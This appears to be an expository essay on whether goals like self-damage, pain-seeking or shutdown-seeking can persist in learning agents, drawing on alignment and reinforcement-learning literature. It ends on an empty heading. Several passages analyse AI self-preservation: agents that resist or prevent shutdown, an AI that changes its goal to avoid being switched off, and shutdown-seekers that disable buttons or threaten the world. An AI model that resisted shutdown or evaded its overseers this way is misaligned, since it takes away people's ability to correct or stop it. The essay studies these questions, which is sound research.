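# Can some goals undermine themselves in agents that learn?

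## Goals, intelligence and the ways a goal can fail to last

A self-undermining goal is one whose pursuit tends to remove the goal itself, the agent that holds it, or the agent's ability to pursue it. A simple candidate is the goal of a machine that aims only to damage its own body, because each success leaves less of the machine to continue. Much of the discussion starts from the orthogonality thesis, a claim about artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could seek pain, damage or surprise for its own sake. Whether it could keep seeking them is a separate question. Doubts come from several sources, including active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to make an agent's observations less improbable under its own model.

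### What a learning agent is

The usual formal model has an agent and an environment that take turns. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes it in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the results of their actions. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief gives a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action it is considering. In this formalism, learning is the change in these predictions as the history grows. The agent's policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history.

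The agent's goal is represented by a utility function, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1 and so ranks outcomes from worst to best. Reward is a special case in which each percept contains an observation and a number, and the utility at each step is the latest number. Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its utility function ranks the thing high and its policy selects actions accordingly, whether or not the agent feels anything.

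Utility that comes later usually counts for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) if no single utility exceeds 1. The size of γ can determine whether an agent destroys itself. Suppose one act yields a utility of 1 immediately but wrecks the agent, so that every later step yields 0, while restraint yields 0.2 at every step forever. Restraint then has a total utility of 0.2/(1 − γ), which is 0.4 if γ is 0.5 and 2 if γ is 0.9. An agent that reasons correctly will therefore wreck itself if its γ is 0.5 but not if its γ is 0.9.

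A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), contrast final goals with instrumental goals, which are only means to an end. A runner who wants to get fit tolerates aching legs. An agent with pain as its final goal would run in order to ache, and would stop running as soon as it found something that hurt more. Learning constantly changes an agent's means but, in the standard picture, does not change its final goal.

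### The orthogonality thesis and Bostrom's exception

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

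Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports a similar definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition restricts which goals an agent should have. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but replies that the man could still predict and plan impeccably, which is all the thesis requires. A bizarre attitude to suffering is therefore not evidence of low intelligence in this sense.

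The thesis also implies little about what anyone is likely to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise reads it as a claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent of the relevant kind.

Bostrom notes that a very simple system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. He also notes that minds that can modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints". If a clever mind urgently wanted to be stupid, for example, it might soon lose its cleverness. According to *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom's 2014 book also lists agents that alter their own intelligence as an exception. Miller and colleagues go further and call the case a counterexample to the thesis. Bostrom imagines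 a graph on which every possible agent is a point with a level of intelligence and a goal. The clever mind that wants to be stupid starts at one point on this graph and moves to another as it loses intelligence. Whether it is an exception or a counterexample therefore depends on whether the thesis is about having a goal or keeping it.

### Survival and unchanged goals as means

Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means, such as survival, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do something to advance it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being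 turned off because it could then play no more chess.

Keeping the same final goal is also a means to achieving it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to thumbtacks. At that point it can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, so it will almost certainly reject the switch. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that the chess robot would object even to an added liking for checkers, since playing checkers would take time away from chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches the same conclusion formally, for an agent that uses its existing values to evaluate possible changes to itself. Bostrom considers unchanged goals in one sense more fundamental than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself may lose any particular body or machine without harm to its goal.

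Staying alive and staying the same therefore help an agent achieve most goals. Self-undermining goals are those that one or the other makes harder to achieve.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain means would help achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values weigh against it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to survival, which may help an agent achieve one goal without serving its goals as a whole, once each is given its proper weight. Experiments have so far done little to show that agents will pursue such means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies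 two studies of self-preservation in AI models and rates their support as weak, because both used artificial crises and told the models explicitly what goal to pursue.

There is also a dispute about whether goal preservation follows from means-ends reasoning. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because once the goal is gone, the agent no longer needs the means. In a thread of the same title on the forum LessWrong, a critic answers with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic holds that Marian goes wrong when she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing a course that rules it out. The critic seems right about an agent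 that ranks whole futures by its present utility function, because on the first day the unpainted wall already counts against not pressing the button. An agent that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment lacks this reason to press it. Goal stability thus depends on how an agent evaluates its future, as well as on how intelligent it is.

### Four questions about one goal

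Arguments over strange goals often run together four questions that need separate answers.

Some goals are incoherent. Yudkowsky's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no amount of skill could achieve because no outcome would count as success. Other goals are coherent, but nobody would know how to pursue them, such as making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero. Damaging one's own body seems, at least at first, to be a coherent goal that is not hard to achieve, since it is clear what would count as success.

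An agent needs more than a sentence stored in memory to have a goal at a given moment. Bostrom notes that a set of motivations may have to connect with the agent's decision processes before the agent can count as having it. Some designs also rule out some goals. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own sensory data, and which could not easily have the goal of filling the world with diamonds. Another design might not have this limit.

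A goal persists, in the sense used here, only if the agent continues to exist, keeps the same final goal and can still pursue it. An agent may lose the means to pursue its goal, or it may remain fully capable but end up with a different one. Yudkowsky accepts that the orthogonality thesis, as he intends it, would be in doubt if agents with most goals faced some special difficulty in working out how to "go on pursuing" them. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though it is not the most likely outcome, that only some goals can stay stable when powerful but limited agents reflect on themselves.

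Whether a goal would arise in the first place depends on evolution, training and the intentions of designers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs in order to survive and flourish. This gives a reason to expect few pain-seeking animals, but it doesn't show that an engineer couldn't build a pain-seeking agent on purpose. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the opposite inference, from the mere possibility of a hostile AI to a strong expectation of one.

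Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An engineer might install a goal that lasts only ten minutes. Another goal might be stable once present, but no natural process or training method would produce it. Some arguments address two of the questions at once. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay, concedes that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible but doubts that such goals would win out among agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete". A goal could fail at any one of those stages and still pass the others.

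### Ways of losing a goal

Even when a goal is coherent and an agent has it, success may end it. A robot whose final goal is to break its own parts may start with its arms and then be unable to reach the rest, so it loses the ability to pursue the goal well before it stops existing. A mind that wants to be stupid, which is Bostrom's example, loses its competence in the same way, though its body may stay undamaged. Whether a loss of competence undermines a goal depends on what the goal still requires. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it has little further use for. Bostrom offers this as an example of how less intelligence can suit an agent's ends.

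An agent may also have reason to rewrite its goal. Omohundro describes an agent whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function is zero. The agent does best by overwriting that function with zero. Omohundro calls this case obscure, but there are more ordinary ones. Miller and colleagues give the general rule that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current function. To avoid being switched off, their paperclip-maker gives up some of its goal to save the rest. It makes its programmers' wishes part of its own final goal, because a promise without a real change of goal would not convince them. Bostrom lists further motives, such as the wish to satisfy others who care what the agent's goals are, or to save the storage taken up by parts of a utility function that will hardly ever matter.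 People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake in a way they do not yet.

Learning can make a goal harder to satisfy even if the agent never decides to change it. Suppose an agent's reward at each step is one minus the probability it had given to the latest observation, and it is watching a lamp that alternates between red and green. At first it gives each colour a probability of one half and receives 0.5 a step. Once it has learned to predict the next colour with a probability of 0.99, it receives 0.01. Its goal has not changed, but the lamp now provides almost no reward, so the agent must look for something else that it cannot yet predict.

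In other designs, learning alters the goal itself. In value learning, for example, the agent works out its utility function from experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the function changes as the agent learns, an agent that judges the future by its present function will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. A goal may also have to change when the agent's model of the world improves. If the agent wants more of something that the improved model doesn't contain, it has to translate the goal into the new model's terms, and the translation may not be faithful.

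Finally, selection can remove a goal from a population even if every agent keeps its own. If half of a population seeks out injury, and its members therefore leave nine copies of themselves for every ten that the others leave, injury-seekers will make up about half of one per cent of the population after fifty generations. Competition can also lead agents to change their own goals. In a story by Miller and colleagues, thousands of AIs compete at the edge of survival, and each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little of its original goal for one that makes other AIs treat it better. The survivors end up with almost the same utility function, and the one that started out making paperclips now gives them only a small share of the weight. This pressure depends on rivals. Where one AI is by far the most powerful agent, Miller and colleagues expect no such convergence and hold that the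 orthogonality thesis applies in full.

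## Goals whose pursuit damages or ends the agent

Selection needs a population, but a single agent can lose its goal if acting on that goal raises the chance that the agent stops existing. How soon the agent is destroyed depends partly on how much it damages itself at a time, and an agent that plans ahead can choose that amount.

### How much damage to choose

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to damage its own body. At each step it chooses an amount of damage x between 0 and 1 and receives a utility of x. It then dies with probability x²/2, after which it receives no further utility. Damage of 0.1 has a 1 in 200 chance of killing the agent, and damage of 1 has a 1 in 2 chance.

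If the agent chooses the same x at every step, its expected discounted utility V has two parts. One is the utility of the present step, and the other is the discounted value of carrying on, multiplied by the chance that the agent survives to do so:

V = x + γ(1 − x²/2)V, which gives V = x / (1 − γ(1 − x²/2)).

V is highest at x = √(2(1 − γ)/γ) when γ is at least 2/3. When γ is lower, this formula gives a value above 1, so the agent does best at the maximum, x = 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, the best x is about 0.14, which gives a V of about 7.1, compared with about 2.0 at x = 1. With γ = 0.5, the best choice is x = 1.

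| γ | Best x | V at best x | V at x = 1 | Risk of death per step at best x | Expected life in steps at best x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 1.82 | 11% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.11 | 1.98 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 22.4 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 999 |

A far-sighted damage-seeker therefore limits the damage it does at each step. With γ = 0.99, it does about a seventh of what it could, but it can expect to live for 99 steps instead of two, so it does about seven times as much damage over its life. The short-sighted agent destroys itself, which is not a mistake under its own utility function.

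Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that a known, constant risk of death has exactly the same effect as a discount factor, so γ can stand for the chance of surviving from one step to the next. In the damage model, the agent's discount factor is multiplied by its chance of surviving each step. If an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses x = 1, each step counts for only 0.495 times as much as the one before. At the agent's best choice of x, each step counts for 0.98 times as much, and the risk per step is about the same as the 1 per cent by which the agent already discounts.

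The case for rationing depends on small injuries being disproportionately safe. In this model, ten injuries of size 0.1 carry a combined risk of death of about 5 per cent. If the chance of death were x/2 instead of x²/2, that risk would be 40 per cent, and even the agent with γ = 0.99 would do best at x = 1. If the agent received no utility from a fatal injury, the agent with γ = 0.5 would also ration a little, doing best at an x of about 0.7.

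The model ignores that real damage accumulates, as it does for the robot that breaks its own arms first. The model's agent also knows the exact risk, which a real agent would have to estimate. But a real agent might repair itself between injuries, which would make self-maintenance a means to more damage. Pain would be a different goal from damage, since an agent can receive a pain signal without being injured. An agent that can edit its own code might also find ways to register damage that never occurred.

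### Reasons to survive

Bostrom's argument for survival as a means applies even to an agent that wants damage, because it requires only a goal that extends into the future, and doing damage tomorrow is such a goal. V measures how strong the agent's reason to survive is. When someone switches off a damage-seeker with γ = 0.99, it loses about 7.1 units of expected utility, while one with γ = 0.5 loses 1.3. The patient agent would therefore give up much more to stay on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button.

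*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes, among other conditions on the agent's preferences, that the agent cares only about results and not about tampering as such. Under these conditions, the agent prevents anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. So a strange goal doesn't by itself make an agent careless about its survival, because its choice depends on whether it expects to get more of what it wants by continuing.

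Other results suggest that most goals favour continuing to operate. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for most reward functions, policies with the best long-run average reward tend to avoid a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. In Thorstad's summary, it takes "a very particular reward function" to make shutdown attractive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function under which a sufficiently patient agent does better by not shutting down. If there are many states the agent can keep returning to, each function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that don't.

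These results count possible reward functions, however, so they can't settle what follows from one particular goal. A damage-seeker might well have one of the exceptional functions. Suppose its own destruction counts as one last injury, worth 50 times the ordinary maximum. The agent with γ = 0.99 then stops rationing damage and chooses x = 1, because an early death is now worth more to it than a long life of minor injuries. The reply that a damage-seeker has reason to survive therefore holds only if being destroyed is worth less to it than the damage it could still do to itself.

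An agent's reason to survive also need not depend on keeping a particular body. Bostrom points out that a software agent can copy itself, and a damage-seeker could do the same. If it has enough spare bodies for a copy with the same goal to take over each time one fails, it can choose x = 1 at every step and expect a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Pursuing the goal then no longer conflicts with the goal's persistence.

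### Death as missing probability

An agent can place a value on its own death even if nothing in its design specifies one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how this can happen unnoticed in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Some of the programs that AIXI treats as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts may add up to less than 1.

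Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the only two possible percepts, the remaining 0.1 is its estimated chance of death. An agent in this formalism chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

They compare this with a more familiar way to represent death, as a state the agent can't leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Their Theorem 5 shows that the two are equivalent for a reward-maximizing agent if the death state's reward is zero. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the expected total, and neither does a reward of zero. The agent therefore behaves as if death were worth zero, even though its designers never specified this.

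Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows its true environment. By Theorem 7, if no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth exactly zero, and under the theorem's assumptions some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive. By Theorem 8, an agent whose rewards are all negative takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available, because zero is the best total it can get. Neither theorem covers actions that only risk death. The damage-seeker with γ = 0.5 has no negative rewards, yet it accepts an even chance of death at every step.

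This makes the choice of zero point for rewards unusually important. If agents never died, adding the same number to every reward would add the same total to every policy and change no decisions. When an agent can die, a longer life collects the added number more times, while the reward after death stays at zero. In the damage model, subtracting 0.5 from every reward moves the agent with γ = 0.99 from x = 0.14 to x = 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's decisions.

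Two engineers might each try to build an agent that wants damage and get opposite results. If one rewards damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other penalizes its absence on a scale from −1 to 0, both agents rank the possible injuries at any one step in the same order, but the first has a reason to stay alive and the second has a reason to die. An engineer could avoid this difference by representing death explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. "Seeking damage" is therefore an incomplete description of a goal unless it also specifies how damage compares with not existing.

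Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for treating missing probability as death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The difference can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If missing probability means death, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the agent still counts on 1, the lowest reward in this environment, for each step it can't predict. The risky policy then has a value of 4/3 and beats the safe one.

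### Why survivors underestimate the danger

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it has trouble learning about its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a dangerous environment with a safe twin, which predicts the same perceptions if the agent survives but has no chance of death. They prove (Theorem 10) that AIXI's belief in the dangerous environment never rises relative to its belief in the twin, and falls each time AIXI survives a risk of death. This is because only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

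Suppose an agent starts out believing it equally likely that each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death or no risk. After it survives 20 steps, it gives the dangerous possibility a probability of about 11 per cent. If the danger is real, only about 12 per cent of such agents live that long, but all of them will have become more confident that they are safe. By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, even if the true chance doesn't.

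Watching other machines break would not correct the error, because the safe twin predicts the same breakages and exempts only the agent itself. An agent could avoid the problem by giving such self-exempting hypotheses no initial weight, but AIXI gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. An agent's estimate of its risk similarly falls as it survives if it knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is. In one case Fedus and colleagues describe, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk the agent expects at the start. For an agent still alive at t, this implies an estimated risk of k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.01 by t = 90.

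A far-sighted damage-seeker limits the damage it seeks only because it expects damage to kill it. If its estimate of the risk falls to a fiftieth of the true figure, an agent with γ = 0.99 will calculate that x = 1 is its best choice, and from then on it will have a 50% chance of dying at each step. Few agents would reach such a low estimate by learning alone. An agent that began by considering the danger and the safe twin equally likely would have to survive a series of risks that kills about 49 in 50. An agent that began overconfident would need much less luck to reach the same estimate.

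An agent that avoids an action it believes is dangerous will keep that belief, because it never tests it. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with one safe action and one equivalent to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets the evidence against the danger that surviving a jump would provide. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but only if it doesn't jump.

Other learning agents come to harm because they are not cautious enough, whatever their final goal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that explore so thoroughly that, in any computable environment, they eventually do as well as any agent could from the position they have reached. Assuming that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent, with probability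 1, either dies or ends up with no further opportunity to die, which they regard as a severe loss of ability. The agent keeps trying everything because it can never rule out that one more try would bring maximal reward forever. If an experiment it keeps repeating has even a small fixed chance of killing it, its chance of surviving them all approaches zero.

AIXI doesn't explore that thoroughly and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a simplified agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe action that pays 0.5. A second action might begin to pay 1 at some unknown time or never pay anything. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to keep taking the safe action. An agent that wants to find out how much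 damage it can survive faces the same choice and may do best never to find out.

These results have little bearing on gradual damage. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. An injury can change what AIXI perceives and what its actions achieve, or end the interaction, but it can't make AIXI forgetful or confused. Well before it dies, a physical agent that damages its own processor may lose the competence it needs for rationing.

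### Goals that end on success

Some goals require the agent to end. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. To get useful work from such an AI, its designers would put obstacles in its way. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learned to crack the lock, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards, as in the work of Martin and colleagues, as one way to give an AI this goal.

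A task with a definite end point may not give the agent a reason to stop. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that maximizes expected utility, is never completely certain of anything and wants only to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it might be 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it can still reduce the remaining doubt by making more or checking again, and it has nothing else it would rather do. If the goal is exactly a thousand, the AI has a reason not to make extra ones, but it may count them over and over. A deadline helps, but not if the AI is unsure what time it is.

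An agent may also put off finishing forever. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent that doesn't discount the future can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t at any step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so there is no best time to collect it, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. The undiscounted damage-seeker faces a similar problem. Its expected lifetime damage is 2/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, but at x = 0 it does no damage at all.

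An agent whose goal is to shut down avoids endless checking, because once it succeeds it is no longer there to check. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent might wrongly believe it had made a thousand paperclips but could hardly believe wrongly that it had ceased to exist. However, the exact goal matters a great deal. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown may first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. One that has learned to want as many shutdowns as possible has a reason to preserve itself, since it needs someone to restart it each time. One that wants to press the shutdown button may disconnect the button first and then keep pressing it. An AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to ensure that none is still running.

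Permanent shutdown is a self-undermining goal because success removes the agent, but it isn't self-defeating, because the agent gets everything it wants. A far-sighted damage-seeker that chooses x = 1 because it has misjudged the risk does worse by its own standard, getting 2.0 units when it could have had 7.1. A short-sighted one dies just as quickly but gets the most it could have had. In these examples, an agent that reasons correctly from accurate beliefs never frustrates its own goal, though pursuing that goal may soon end the agent.

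Greater ability makes a patient damage-seeker less likely to kill itself by mistake, because it estimates its risks more accurately, but a more capable shutdown-seeker tends to end sooner. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a very capable shutdown-seeker might shut down immediately, before doing any useful work. While it is still running, it has the usual reason to keep its goal, and they expect it to resist any attempt to remove that goal.

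## Pain as a warning signal and pain as a goal

An agent that seeks pain does not necessarily seek damage, because "pain" can mean at least four things: damage to the body, the signal that registers the damage, the unpleasant feeling that usually follows or, in machine learning, a negative reward. When a child touches a hot stove, these occur almost together. The skin burns, nerve fibres fire, and the child feels something unpleasant and becomes less likely to touch the stove again. But damage and the signal can also occur separately. A tumour can grow for months without setting off any signal, and capsaicin, the compound that makes chili peppers hot, activates heat-sensitive nerve endings without burning anything.

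### What a pain-seeker might want

Unlike an agent that seeks damage, an agent that seeks the pain signal does not have to be injured to get what it wants. A robot whose final goal is a high reading on its damage sensor might get one by warming the sensor, without harming any working part. The goal endangers the robot only if injury is the easiest way to produce the reading.

Only an agent with feelings can seek the unpleasant feeling of pain, so many machines may be unable to have this goal. An agent that can have it faces a conflict, because an unpleasant feeling normally motivates an agent to end it.

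If pain is modeled as negative reward, the idea of seeking pain comes close to contradicting itself. Reward in this formalism is the quantity that the agent tries to maximize, so an agent that sought negative reward would be trying to maximize and minimize the same quantity. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward of −1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and so learns to avoid walls. An engineer who wants it to seek "pain" flips the sign, so that each collision earns +1. The robot then learns to drive into walls, but the reward it seeks is now positive.

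The phrase makes sense if there are two separate numbers. For example, a designer might show a score on a screen and give the agent a utility function equal to minus that score. The agent would then try to lower the score, and each fall would be a gain by its own utility function. An agent may also accept a negative reward now to get a larger positive one later, but then the negative reward is not its goal.

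### Why animals avoid what harms them

In *Principles of Psychology*, the philosopher Herbert Spencer gave an evolutionary explanation of why pain and harm usually go together. Henry Sidgwick quotes the argument in *Methods of Ethics*. Spencer takes "pleasure" to mean "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there", and "pain" to mean a feeling we try to get rid of and keep out. Creatures that tried to keep the feelings that go with injurious actions, and to get rid of those that go with beneficial ones, would persist in what harmed them, avoid what they needed and soon die out. The surviving lines must therefore be those in which, on average, agreeable feelings go with activities that maintain life.

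Spencer defines pain as the feeling a creature tries to expel, so by his definitions no creature could seek it. His doomed creature seeks pleasure and gets it from injury, much as the robot with the flipped sign gets positive reward from walls. His argument is therefore about which actions bring the feelings a creature seeks.

William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, credits the argument to Spencer and others and adds an example. If an animal took enough pleasure in suffocation to put its head under water, it would "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes". James used the argument against the theory that animals and people are conscious automata, whose feelings accompany brain activity but have no effect on it. If that were true, he argued, burns could be delightful and breathing could be agony without changing how any animal behaved, so selection could not have matched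 feelings to what is good for the body.

A defender of the automaton theory could reply that a law of nature ties each feeling to a kind of brain activity, and that selection acts on the brain activity. That would not explain why the activity that makes an animal pull away comes with an unpleasant feeling rather than a pleasant one. Whichever side is right, selection removes an animal that enjoys suffocation because the animal puts its head under water, so the argument applies equally to an unfeeling animal that does the same.

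Both authors allow for exceptions. James mentions drunkenness, which is harmful but delightful to many people, and says that the exceptions involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He cites the physiologist Fick's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would now be born hating it or human nerves would have come to tolerate it. Selection can therefore remove either the taste for a harmful thing or the harm it does. If it removes the harm, the creature goes on seeking the same thing, and the goal no longer undermines itself.

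Sidgwick points out that Spencer claims only that pleasure matches benefit "on the average". A species that enjoys some harmful acts may survive if it has enough other advantages. Spencer himself admitted that civilization had disturbed the natural connections between pleasure and benefit. Sidgwick adds that people can develop intense pleasures that do nothing to preserve them, as long as something else keeps them alive. His example is people of leisure, who get their food, clothing and shelter through the institution of private property.

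A designed agent could be in a similar position, because an engineer can reward a robot for injuring itself, and the robot has no earlier generations in which a preference for injury could have died out. The selection argument implies that such a robot would be at a disadvantage if it had to maintain itself and compete with others, but not that it would fail if a repair crew looked after it.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen calls evolved sensations such as taste "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste selects against eating a poisonous berry by making the animal spit it out before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that, unlike organisms, large language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to maintain themselves. If he is right, the evolution of pain gives no reason to expect a language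 model either to avoid or to seek damage to the hardware it runs on.

People born unable to feel pain show how much it normally protects us. In 2006 geneticists described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. The children had mutations in SCN9A, a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to work. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which adults noticed only later, when a child limped or stopped using a limb. The geneticists had begun with another boy, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof. These children could be hurt while pursuing ordinary goals, without wanting injury, because they felt no pain to make them stop.

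### Reward as the repair of a bodily need

Selection explains why animals dislike what harms them, but an individual animal still has to learn which actions to avoid. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model this by deriving reward from the state of the body. Each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's present state and the set point. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

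r = D(before) − D(after).

If an animal is two degrees too cold, warming by one degree gives a reward of 1 and cooling by another degree gives a reward of −1. In this model, punishment is a move away from the set point. The full model measures distance from the set point across many variables and can give extra weight to large deviations.

Without discounting, the rewards along a path add up in a simple way. Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the ends:

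(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ.

An animal that starts at distance 2 from its set point and returns to it gets a total reward of 2. If it first strays to distance 4, it loses 2 and then gains 4 as it returns, so the total is still 2. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards is therefore indifferent between the two paths, even if the longer one threatens its survival.

Discounting removes this indifference. For paths that end at the set point, Keramati and Gutkin prove that the discounted total is

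D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

With γ = 0.9, a deviation that goes from 2 to 1 to 0 yields a discounted reward of 1.9, while one that goes from 2 to 4 to 0 yields only 1.6. Since the starting deviation D₀ is fixed, the path with the most discounted reward also has the least discounted deviation. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward keeps an animal's body stable only if the animal discounts future rewards.

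The model also accounts for animals that accept one deviation from a healthy state to prevent another. In one experiment, rats heard or saw a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance to offset the expected fall. An observer who saw only the ninth day might mistakenly think the rats were seeking an unhealthy temperature.

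In a further simulation, the agent starts 30 units from its set point, knows nothing about which states are dangerous, and moves one unit at a time. At first it moves at random and is unlikely to take many steps in a row in the same direction, so it soon returns to states it has visited, where it has learned that moving outwards brings punishment. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. These agents stay away from extreme states without having to learn what happens there.

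### Reversing the sign

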